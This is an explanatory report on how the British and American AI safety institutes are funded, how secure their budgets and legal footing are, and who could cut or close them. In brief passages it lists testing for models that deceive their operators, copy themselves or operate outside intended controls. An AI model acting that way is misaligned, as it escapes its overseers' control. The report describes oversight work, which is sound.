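# Government funding for AI safety institutes and why it is easily reversed

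## What AI safety institutes are and how governments pay for them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two within days of each other in the autumn of 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organizations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

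Governments rarely paid for AI safety work before 2023, and they can still easily change their minds about funding it. Of the two oldest institutes, the British one has so far continued its work with more money, while the American one has survived on flat funding, with changes to its name, mission and leadership.

### What an institute does

Most of the work is testing. A company gives the institute's staff access to a frontier model (one among the most capable at a given time), often before the public can use it, and the staff try to find out what it can do that might hurt people. The British body's founding paper, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for early tests:

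- whether a model would help someone mount a cyberattack or obtain a weapon;
- harms to society, such as manipulation and biased output;
- how easily an attacker can break the model's safeguards;
- abilities that could put a model beyond human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The institute's tests have no pass or fail result. The department wrote that the institute would not label any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. The tests give early warning to companies and ministers, who decide how to respond.

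Because the science of such tests is young, the institutes also research how to measure abilities that testers tend to underestimate and how to make models safer. By mid-2026 the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had more than 100 technical staff and was giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Finally, the institutes advise policymakers. The British institute briefs those in Britain and allied countries on what new models can do, and in mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

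The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same core tasks. Staff make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also assess adversaries' models for security flaws and hidden behavior, help industry write voluntary standards, and represent American interests against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

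Neither body is a regulator, which could demand documents, set conditions and punish a firm that refused. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill. It is also not mainly a research funder, which would pass most of its budget to universities and outside laboratories. It mobilizes more than £15 million in grants, but its own staff produce most of its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it should stay that way, because moving into research funding would overstretch the technical staff who are its main asset.

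The two institutes differ from regulators in funding as well as power. Many regulators are funded by a levy, a compulsory charge on the industry they oversee, so they depend less on securing tax revenue each year. The institutes have no such income.

### How the two bodies began

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million. Its jobs were safety research and testing, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it, and the leading AI companies pledged to give it priority access to their models.

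Six months later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce would become an institute. The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that this was a "more permanent structure". The institute launched on 2 November, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that it took over only the safety research and testing, while the taskforce's other two jobs stayed in the department as policy work. The summit also gave the institute a role abroad. According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety, and 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations.

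The UK government's announcement of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used the phrase "permanent footing". The phrase was based on a promise in the founding paper that the institute would receive the taskforce's 2024–25 funding again each year for the rest of the decade, provided it continued to show that it needed that much public money.

The American institute grew out of an executive order, a presidential directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. President Biden signed the order, which concerned AI, in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The GAO, Congress's audit office, counted more than 100 requirements for agencies in the order. The week Biden signed it, the Commerce Department announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that NIST would set up an institute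 to support the duties the order had given the department. The announcement included a plan to work with the new British institute and coincided with the Bletchley summit, which Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended.

Congress followed with money four months later, when the March 2024 spending bill gave NIST up to $10 million to establish the institute. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called it a down payment and announced it in a press release titled *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* (Senate Democrats). In Britain, the founding paper describes the taskforce as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI, with more money than any other nation was investing. Both claims come from politicians praising their own budgets, but neither government had a dedicated body, or a budget for one, before 2023. Public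 money for AI research in general is older, and NIST had an AI measurement program before it had an institute.

### A key to the names

The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* remarked that the British body had already gone through "a bevy of names in its short life" by its launch. Both it and the US body have changed names since, so this report calls them "the UK institute" and "the US center" throughout.

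| From | The UK institute | The US center |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, before November | Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce | (did not exist) |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (AISI) | no change |
| June 2025 | no change | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| By October 2026 | no change | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

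NIST credits the June 2025 change to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The newest name fits a wider switch under President Trump from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department extended the switch to its emails, websites and job titles in October 2026.

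### How money reaches the UK institute

In Britain, funding starts with a Spending Review, in which the Treasury, the finance ministry, sets how much each department may spend in each of the next several years. Departments submit bids, officials negotiate, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the Treasury, settles the totals. The Chancellor can stop the institute's funding at this stage. So can the minister who heads the institute's department, by leaving it out of the bid or ranking it low. The result is a government plan, not a law, so a later review or a new Chancellor can reopen it.

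Departments cannot spend the money in their plans until Parliament approves it. Every year the government puts a request for each department, called an Estimate, before the House of Commons, and an act of Parliament then grants the money for that year. This is formally the strongest check in the system, but it rarely constrains spending. Members of Parliament can reduce or reject an Estimate but cannot raise it, a government with a majority wins the vote, and the Commons has not refused one in about a century. Members also vote on a department's large totals, so they never vote separately on a unit that spends tens of millions of pounds inside a department that spends billions.

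Ministers and senior officials in the department therefore set the institute's budget when they divide up what Parliament has granted. They can give the institute less than last year, or shift money away from it during the year within Treasury rules, and Parliament may learn of it only from the accounts. A ring-fence, a rule that money given for one purpose may not be spent on another, would restrict these choices. Without one, the institute competes for money with everything else the department wants to do. Under the founding paper, the institute's money came from the government's research and development budget, so its most likely competitors are other kinds of research.

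A small group, the ministers of the day, thus controls every important step. This is also why the institute could start so quickly. Sunak wanted a taskforce in April 2023 and had one, with a research team and £100 million, well before the end of the year. No separate branch of government could have delayed him. His ministers' promise of funding to the end of the decade bound them politically while they held office, but it placed no legal duty on the government that replaced them in 2024.

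### How money reaches the US center

The American process is longer, and more people can block the funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process* explains that it begins with the President's budget request, due on the first Monday in February. The center's share of the request passes through NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office, and any of them can remove it. The main table of NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the center's funding within a broader line for artificial intelligence rather than separately. The justification some pages later shows that NIST wants to add $16 million to the center's base of $11 million. That is the only increase in NIST's request, which cuts or ends most of the agency's other programs.

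Congress does not have to follow the president's budget request. For fiscal year 2026, President Trump requested no money for the Commerce Department's economic development programs, but Congress gave them $400 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

Congress uses two kinds of law to set up and fund programs. An authorization creates a program or permits spending on it up to a stated level. An appropriation supplies the money, normally for one year. The sum in an authorization is only guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process*. An agency cannot commit funds without an appropriation.

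In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. Passing that draft would not in itself give the center any money, because Congress would still have to appropriate it. Later that month the House Science Committee approved a bill of Obernolte's to put the center into law but put off possible changes to funding levels, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee, either chamber or the President can stop a bill like this. The center would then lack the legal security of a statute, but its funding would not be cut as a result, since Congress has funded it since 2024 without such a law.

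The center's money comes through the annual appropriations bill for Commerce, Justice and science, one of twelve such bills. The appropriations committees write it, both chambers must pass it and the President must sign it, so each of them can block it. They can also shrink the account that funds the center. The House's 2026 draft set aside $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programs, excluding members' local projects. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts the equivalent figure for the year before at $843.9 million. An increase for the center would have to come out of this smaller account, leaving less for the other laboratory programs.

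Federal Budget IQ reports that the statement accompanying the fiscal year 2026 spending act directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of work through the center. NIST would violate the instruction if it spent only $40 million on AI research, but based on the wording alone, it could spend $2 million through the center, or nothing, and still comply. The NIST director and the Commerce secretary therefore have the final decision on how much of the $10 million to spend.

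Congress has put some limits on that discretion. The same agreement requires agencies to submit a spending plan within 45 days and forbids them to cut or divert money from any listed program without the committees' prior approval. These rules may do little to protect a sum that has a ceiling but no minimum, because an agency that spends less than the ceiling can say it has cut nothing.

Often the regular bills are not ready when the fiscal year begins on 1 October. Congress then passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's funding level. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes this funding as temporary, though lately it has lasted for months. This is a nuisance for an old agency, but it can leave a new unit with no money, because the unit has no previous year's funding to continue. In March 2024 the whole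 Commerce Department was still running at 2023 levels, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*, and in 2023 Congress had not yet appropriated any money for an AI safety institute.

The center is now in a milder version of the same position. The House cleared the current stopgap on 1 September 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and it runs out on 11 December. None of the regular bills for the year was ready at the end of November, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, as expecting another stopgap until February or March. Even if nobody opposes the center, the extra $16 million remains a request until Congress passes a regular bill or writes an exception into the stopgap. If Congress passes neither a regular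 bill nor another stopgap, agencies face their third funding lapse of 2026.

### What fragility means

An institute's fragility is how easily someone could change its money, legal basis, mission, political control or access in ways that work against its purpose, whether or not anyone has done so. A rough test is to count the people who would have to agree. Two or three ministers can change the British institute's budget. Openly abolishing the American center's budget line requires both chambers of Congress and the President, but one official may be able to underspend it.

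Money includes both the size of a commitment and how long it lasts. Legal basis is how the body was created. If an act of the legislature sets out a body's existence and duties, only another act can remove them, whereas a minister can close a body that a minister created. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that with no law behind the American institute, "simple department-level action" could shift its scope or end it. Mission means the tasks that officials have given the body. Political control covers who appoints and directs its leaders and who can overrule them. Access is the ability to examine companies' models, which for both institutes depends largely on the companies' consent.

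These parts can change one at a time, and in 2026 several did. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the US center "isn't under threat. But it has been sidelined," and reports that it played only a peripheral part in the government's decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models. The center had lost influence even though its budget and legal position were unchanged. In October the White House was planning to move three of the center's senior officials onto its own premises, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. That would shift political control without a vote on funding. In September the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and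 Camilleri. The interruption happened without any British minister making a decision about the institute's budget, legal position or mission.

How easily a program's funding can be cut does not depend only on its size. NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers, receives $175 million a year, about sixteen times the US center's base funding. The President's request for 2027 would end its federal funding, and only the yearly vote in Congress can prevent that. The salary of Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's accounts, is trivial by comparison, but a statute charges it directly to the government's central account, so it needs no annual vote and no minister can withhold it.

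Fragility also differs from decline, because a body's funding can be easy to cut without having been cut. If a legislature halves an agency's budget after long debate and a change in the law, the agency has declined, but it was not fragile, because the cut was hard to make. The UK institute is fragile even though it has grown since 2023, to £66 million a year by its own figure, because the ministers who raised that sum could lower it by the same route.

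## How much money the British and American institutes get, and for how long

Published funding figures for the two institutes mix money that has been promised, requested and set aside. A minister can promise funds years ahead and a president can request them, but an institute can plan on a sum only once a government department or a legislature has set it aside. The table lists these separately. British financial years run from April to March, and American fiscal years from October to September.

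| Body | Period | Sum | Kind of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | From April 2023 | £100m | Promised, to start the taskforce |
| UK institute | To the end of the decade | The 2024–25 amount again each year | Promised in November 2023, if the need continued |
| UK institute | 2025–26 | £66m | Allocated |
| UK institute | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60m a year | Allocated |
| UK institute | Not stated | £120m extra | Announced in October 2026 and included in the Budget |
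| US center | Fiscal 2024 | Up to $10m | Appropriated |
| US center | Fiscal 2025 | About $50m | Requested by President Biden, not granted |
| US center | Fiscal 2025 | Close to the 2024 level | Full-year stopgap |
| US center | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Appropriated |
| US center | Fiscal 2027 | $27m | Requested by President Trump, no regular bill passed |

All of these are plans, requests or ceilings. What an institute spends in a year can be lower or higher.

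### Britain's four-year plan

The £100 million announced in April 2023 was initial funding for all of the taskforce's work, not a yearly budget for safety testing. In November, the government promised to tie funding to its level in a reference year, but did not state an amount. Because the promise was conditional on need, a later minister could have decided that the need had fallen and cut the funding without breaking the promise.

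The Labour government took office in July 2024. In its Spending Review of June 2025, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave the institute £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this came out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which makes the institute's share 12%.

In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published its research budgets to 2029–30, which showed the institute's funding year by year. The institute had £66 million for 2025–26 and would get £60 million in each of the next four years, a cash cut of 9% followed by a freeze. According to a footnote, the money is meant "to maintain current operations". If prices rise at the Bank of England's target of 2% a year, the 2029–30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025–26 budget did.

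Most of the department's other research programs did better. Of the nine in its table, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programs were due to get less in 2026–27 than the year before. Funding for the National Measurement System, which pays for the kind of measurement science that NIST does in America, rises from £130 million to £145 million over the period. CaSE, which campaigns for science funding, highlighted the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose yearly allocation more than doubles, from £184 million to £400 million. Until October 2026, the UK institute's budget looked secure but was shrinking in real terms.

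The institute's funding was also less secure than it looked. DSIT says it now manages research money "in a more agile way", which includes moving funds between years and reassigning money that programs have not spent. It can also "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". The department says its figures are a guide and may not match its year-end accounts. The £66 million is therefore the institute's planned funding for 2025–26, and its actual spending may have been different.

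The department can also change the outcomes it uses to judge its programs. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) says it replaced its priority outcomes in December 2025, eight months into the financial year, after a new Secretary of State arrived. The institute now comes under "technology you can trust", an outcome that particularly emphasizes keeping children healthy online. The outcome's only listed indicator is the share of adults who say they have encountered potentially harmful content or behavior online, so the institute could do excellent work on dangerous AI models for years without affecting it.

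Anyone defending the institute's budget would need other evidence. According to the same report, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers. Its £66 million budget comes to as much as £660,000 per member of technical staff, so a large part presumably goes on computing, grants and other costs besides their pay.

The institute gets about £1 of every £270 in the department's budget. For 2026–27, DSIT asked for £15.2 billion of capital spending, which includes research, and £917.8 million for day-to-day costs. Closing the institute would do little for a minister who needed large savings.

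### The additional £120 million

In October 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, the government added £120 million to the plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money as an investment in the institute for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. The Budget confirmed the funding four days later. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, includes it in a package of more than £700 million that the new Chancellor, John Healey, presented to Parliament on 28 October.

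Neither the Treasury's description of the £120 million nor Koopman's gives a number of years. The sum is most likely a total, because the announcement describes another item, for studying AI's effect on jobs, as £10 million "per year". How much the £120 million adds each year depends on how the department spreads it on top of the £60 million already planned. The dollar figures below use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million.

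| If the £120m covers | Added each year | Yearly total | In dollars | Increase on £60m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120m | £180m | $242m | 200% |
| Three years | £40m | £100m | $134m | 67% |
| Four years | £30m | £90m | $121m | 50% |

The institute seems unlikely to spend all the money in one year, because it would have to triple its spending and then shrink back to its old size, which would be a poor way to hire scarce specialists. Three years fits better, since three financial years of the existing plan remain after March 2027. A four-year spread would include 2026–27, which was already more than half over when the Chancellor spoke.

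If all the money falls within the existing plan, the four-year total rises from £240 million to £360 million, however the department divides it. This more than reverses the squeeze in the 2025 plan. But the extra £120 million does not change the base budget of £60 million a year. Unless a later decision extends the increase, the institute will have to lay off some of its new staff when the extra money runs out.

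In the same package, the Treasury gave biosecurity £165 million, more than it gave the institute. Of that, £100 million is for a new laboratory that OpenAI and Anthropic will also support with model credits. Koopman reports another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Its work is close to the institute's, so if money is tighter in a later year, a minister could decide to merge the two or cut funding for one of them.

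### The American ceiling

The US center's budget has barely changed since Congress set the first $10 million ceiling in March 2024. President Biden then requested about $50 million for the institute and related AI work at NIST in fiscal 2025. Congress never passed the regular spending bills for that year. It extended a stopgap to the end of the year, which kept agencies close to their 2024 funding, so the increase was lost without anyone having to vote against it.

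Congress again appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, Roll Call reported. The center could therefore receive at most around $30 million over the three years, or £22 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. The UK institute is due to receive that much every four and a half months, not counting the additional £120 million.

If prices rise by 3% a year, a flat $10 million will lose about $850,000 of its 2024 purchasing power by 2027 and about $1.6 million by 2030. To keep pace with inflation, the ceiling would have to be $10.9 million in 2027. The loss could leave a small unit unable to employ a few specialists. But inflation explains little of the center's shortage of money, because the increase that Congress did not grant for 2025 was far larger than the purchasing power lost since.

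The Trump administration has also asked for more, requesting $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027. That exceeds the $20 million a year that a pending House bill would authorize. Two administrations with very different views of AI policy have therefore both concluded that the center needs several times its original budget, or close to it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not granted the latest request.

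Even the center's supporters are unsure how much money it needs. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the House bill, called its $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He acknowledged that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

### Comparing the amounts

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million, which is the sum in DSIT's plan for 2026–27. The comparison evidently leaves out the October increase, which would make the British budget about thirteen times the American one if spread over three years.

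The American economy is nearly eight times as large as the British one, so the difference is even greater as a share of national income. By that measure, Britain spends about sixty times as much on its institute as America does, before the increase.

The two budgets do not cover quite the same things, however. The British figure includes grants to outside researchers, and the American center is part of NIST, which also has a large AI program. Adding the $55 million minimum for NIST's AI research in 2026 would bring the American figure to at least two-thirds of Britain's £60 million. That would be generous, because much of NIST's AI research concerns measurement and standards in general, and only the center has the job of testing frontier models for the government.

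Even if Congress granted all $27 million requested for 2027, the American center would have much less money than the UK institute. It would have about a third of the institute's planned £60 million, or a fifth of the British budget if the £120 million runs over three years. The British institute has enough to do its present work and, since October, to expand. Neither government has published a calculation of what adequate testing would cost, so a bigger budget is evidence of stronger commitment but doesn't show that the money is enough.

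### How firm an announced sum is

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing and AI projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced. About £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of powerful computers that the state provides for AI research. The new ministers said the previous government had promised the projects without setting aside money for them.

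The government later restored much of the spending. In the June 2025 Spending Review, Reeves pledged up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Civil Service World reports that the same review funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. DSIT's request to Parliament for 2026–27 included an increase of £150.3 million, mainly for that expansion and for Sovereign AI, a government program that backs British AI companies.

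The supercomputer project lost ten months and resumed with a slightly lower funding limit. A university can wait that long for a machine it has not yet built, but the same gap could do lasting damage to an institute whose staff could earn far more at an AI company. Many of them would probably leave, and the institute would have to recruit again even if the government restored the money.

The ministers who shelved the £1.3 billion kept the institute going. The institute cost far less and already had a team at work, while much of the shelved money was for equipment that nobody had bought. One case isn't enough to tell which of these differences saved it. But the case does show that when a government promises money that is in no department's budget, the next government can drop the promise within weeks.

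The £120 million looks more secure than that. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that every policy in the Budget is fully funded over the forecast period. If so, a future Chancellor could not cancel the increase on the grounds that it had never been paid for. The party that took power in 2024 and the Chancellor who has since taken over also both chose to keep funding the institute.

### How long the money lasts

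On paper, the UK institute's budget is set until March 2030. According to CaSE, the plans DSIT published in October 2025 were its first multi-year research budget since 2022. A multi-year budget lets an institute offer longer contracts, reserve computing power in advance and start research that takes several years.

The institute's funding is planned for more than three years, but the government could revise the later years in about a year, when it holds its 2027 spending review. The review could extend the £120 million addition beyond 2030 or take part of it back. The government will be under financial pressure by then, because the Budget document forecasts that interest on its debt will average £14 billion a year more than was expected in the spring. That yearly increase is more than a hundred times the whole addition to the institute's funding.

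The US center has never had a funding commitment longer than a year, and it often learns its budget late. Its first $10 million arrived in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year it was for. At $10 million a year, the present stopgap covers about $2 million of spending. If Congress passes another stopgap until the end of February and then grants the full 2027 request, the center will have seven months left in the fiscal year to spend an extra $16 million. It will have to hire most of the new staff without knowing whether Congress will pay for them the year after.

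The UK institute's £60 million stays in the department's plan for next year unless ministers remove it, but the US center's funding lapses after 11 December unless Congress and the President agree on another law.

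## The legal basis of each institute and who can abolish it

A British prime minister set up the UK institute, and an American cabinet secretary set up the US center. Both acted without legislation, so their successors could close the institutes without repealing a law.

The quickest way to create an AI safety institute is by executive decision, in which a minister or agency head gives a new unit staff, money and a name. A spending law, or the statement that explains it, may later mention the unit. Such a mention shows that the legislature is willing to fund the unit that year, but does not establish it in law. The strongest legal basis is a statute that establishes the body and sets out its duties. Some laws, including those of South Korea and the European Union, fall between a mention in a spending law and a full statutory basis.

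| How the body exists | Who can close it | How | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | The responsible minister or a successor | Reassign its staff and money | UK institute |
| Executive decision, plus a mention in yearly spending measures | The parent department, or Congress | Reorganize it away, or forbid spending on it | US center |
| A law that lets a minister run it | The minister | Stop running it | South Korea's institute |
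| A law that gives its tasks to a larger body | The larger body can dissolve the unit, but only legislators can end the tasks | Reorganize, or amend the law | EU AI Office |
| Statutory footing | The legislature | Pass a repealing act | The US center, if a pending House bill becomes law |

A statute protects an institute more in the United States than in Britain. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any act, and the House of Lords can delay the repeal by only about a year. In the United States, both chambers must pass a repeal, which in practice takes 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the President must sign it.

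Even so, an American president can dismantle most of an agency without a repeal. In 2025 the Trump administration shut down most of the US Agency for International Development, although a 1998 act had made it an independent agency and Congress had not voted to abolish it.

### Closing the UK institute

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute described itself on its website as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. As a unit of a department, it has no separate legal identity. The Secretary of State could close it by moving its staff and money elsewhere, or the Prime Minister could order the closure. Neither would need a vote in Parliament, and members might first learn of the closure from a written statement.

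British governments often reorganize their departments. When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replaced the institute's parent department. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that Kanishka Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July, with posts in the new department and the Cabinet Office. The institute survived the reorganization, but no law required ministers to keep it.

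For now, the institute's best protection is its reputation. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), the official record of a hearing on 30 November, Burnham calls the institute "a global asset" and credits Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. A minister who closed it now would have to explain that to Burnham, but a later Prime Minister may think less of it.

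### Closing the US center

The center has slightly more protection, because Congress has mentioned it in its spending measures. But much of the detail, including the 2026 ceiling of $10 million, appears in explanatory statements and not in the acts themselves. American courts do not treat these statements as binding unless the act adopts them.

A mention in congressional reports may not protect a program, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) shows. The Indian Health Service had run a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest, using part of a lump sum from Congress. Congressional committees had discussed the program in their reports for years. When the service ended it, families sued. The Court ruled unanimously that an agency may decide how to divide a lump sum, and that courts could not review the decision to end the program.

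A Commerce secretary who wanted to fold the center into another part of NIST would be in a similar position. The main obstacle would be the rule that agencies need the appropriations committees' approval before they cut a listed program. Such rules have been legally doubtful since 1983, when the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can control the executive only by passing laws. Agencies usually obey them anyway, because the same committees write their next budget.

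To close the center against the administration's wishes, Congress would have to forbid NIST to spend money on it. If next year's spending measures simply did not mention the center, NIST could probably keep funding it from its general laboratory budget, as agencies do for many units that no law names.

### How the center outlived the Biden order

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department had chosen to set it up to carry out the order's tasks. The revocation removed those tasks, but the institute kept its staff and its agreements with companies.

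NIST also had its own authority to do the work. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to support measurement methods and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, and a March 2024 law provided money for the institute. Neither law required NIST to keep a separate institute, but together they were enough to justify one without the Biden order.

But the repeal did end a reporting requirement. The order had used the Defense Production Act, a law about national emergencies and military supply, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Without that requirement, the institute depended more on what companies chose to share.

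Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a new order telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have closed the institute during that review, but he kept it and renamed it in June. The institute survived because Lutnick decided it was useful, so its survival is weak evidence that its legal basis is strong.

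### The attempts to write the center into law

In April 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Maria Cantwell introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July. In September the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, for a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST. In October more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

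Obernolte tried again in 2026 and got the same committee's unanimous approval on 25 June. According to Roll Call, his new bill would:

- establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation;
- authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total;
- cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire.

Obernolte himself thought both the cap and the funding were too low. Along with his $100 million amendment, he offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more money but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill.

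The cap shows that a statute can restrict a body as well as protect it. NIST can now hire as many specialists for the center as its budget and the general hiring rules allow. If the bill became law and its cap proved too low, Congress would have to pass another law to raise it. Since June the administration has renamed the center CAISSI. The bill would reverse that change and prevent a future secretary from renaming the center without Congress.

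A second route is the draft that Obernolte published with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group immediately objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would give the center more than the separate bill would, but it has far more opponents. Its passage also depends on a much larger dispute over state powers that has nothing to do with testing models.

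Obernolte's bill has few opponents, but it apparently hasn't reached the House floor. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the floor. Obernolte's bill, approved in the last week of June, was presumably one of them.

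The bill will lapse, as the two earlier bills did, unless it passes both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters could still attach it to a larger bill that has to pass in December, which is how many minor measures become law.

Otherwise they will have to start again in a Congress with different leaders. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. A testing law would need someone to write the tests or check the testers. It could give the center firmer legal duties than Obernolte's bill would, or assign the work to another body. The unanimous vote in June suggests that putting the center into law is not a partisan issue, but cross-party support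 in 2024 did not get it into law.

### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation but named no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the next year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

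The campaign group ControlAI says the government also promised, in its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to make the institute a statutory body. Nearly two years later there is no bill, and the institute has the same legal basis it had under Sunak.

Narayan has not ruled out a bill, but he has not committed to one. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour conference soon afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his reasoning that Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to train a frontier language model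 there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers who copy protected works risk being sued by the owners, but that is not a ban on training. Copyright law also does not affect the institute's legal position.

In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (12 October 2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put more weight on expert institutions. His example was the factory inspectorate. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them. The example is odd for a minister in no hurry to legislate, because the Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectorate and gave inspectors their powers. The institute has the expertise Narayan praised, but it has no statutory basis.

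Two parliamentary committees have pressed for legislation. The government must reply to their reports but doesn't have to agree with them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, reported in September. It wants a dedicated AI bill and a single, independent statutory body to monitor harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing, according to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It also wants the most dangerous uses of AI to be illegal and some other high-risk systems to need approval in advance. The announcement mentions the UK institute only as a body that has no statutory power and that developers deal with voluntarily.

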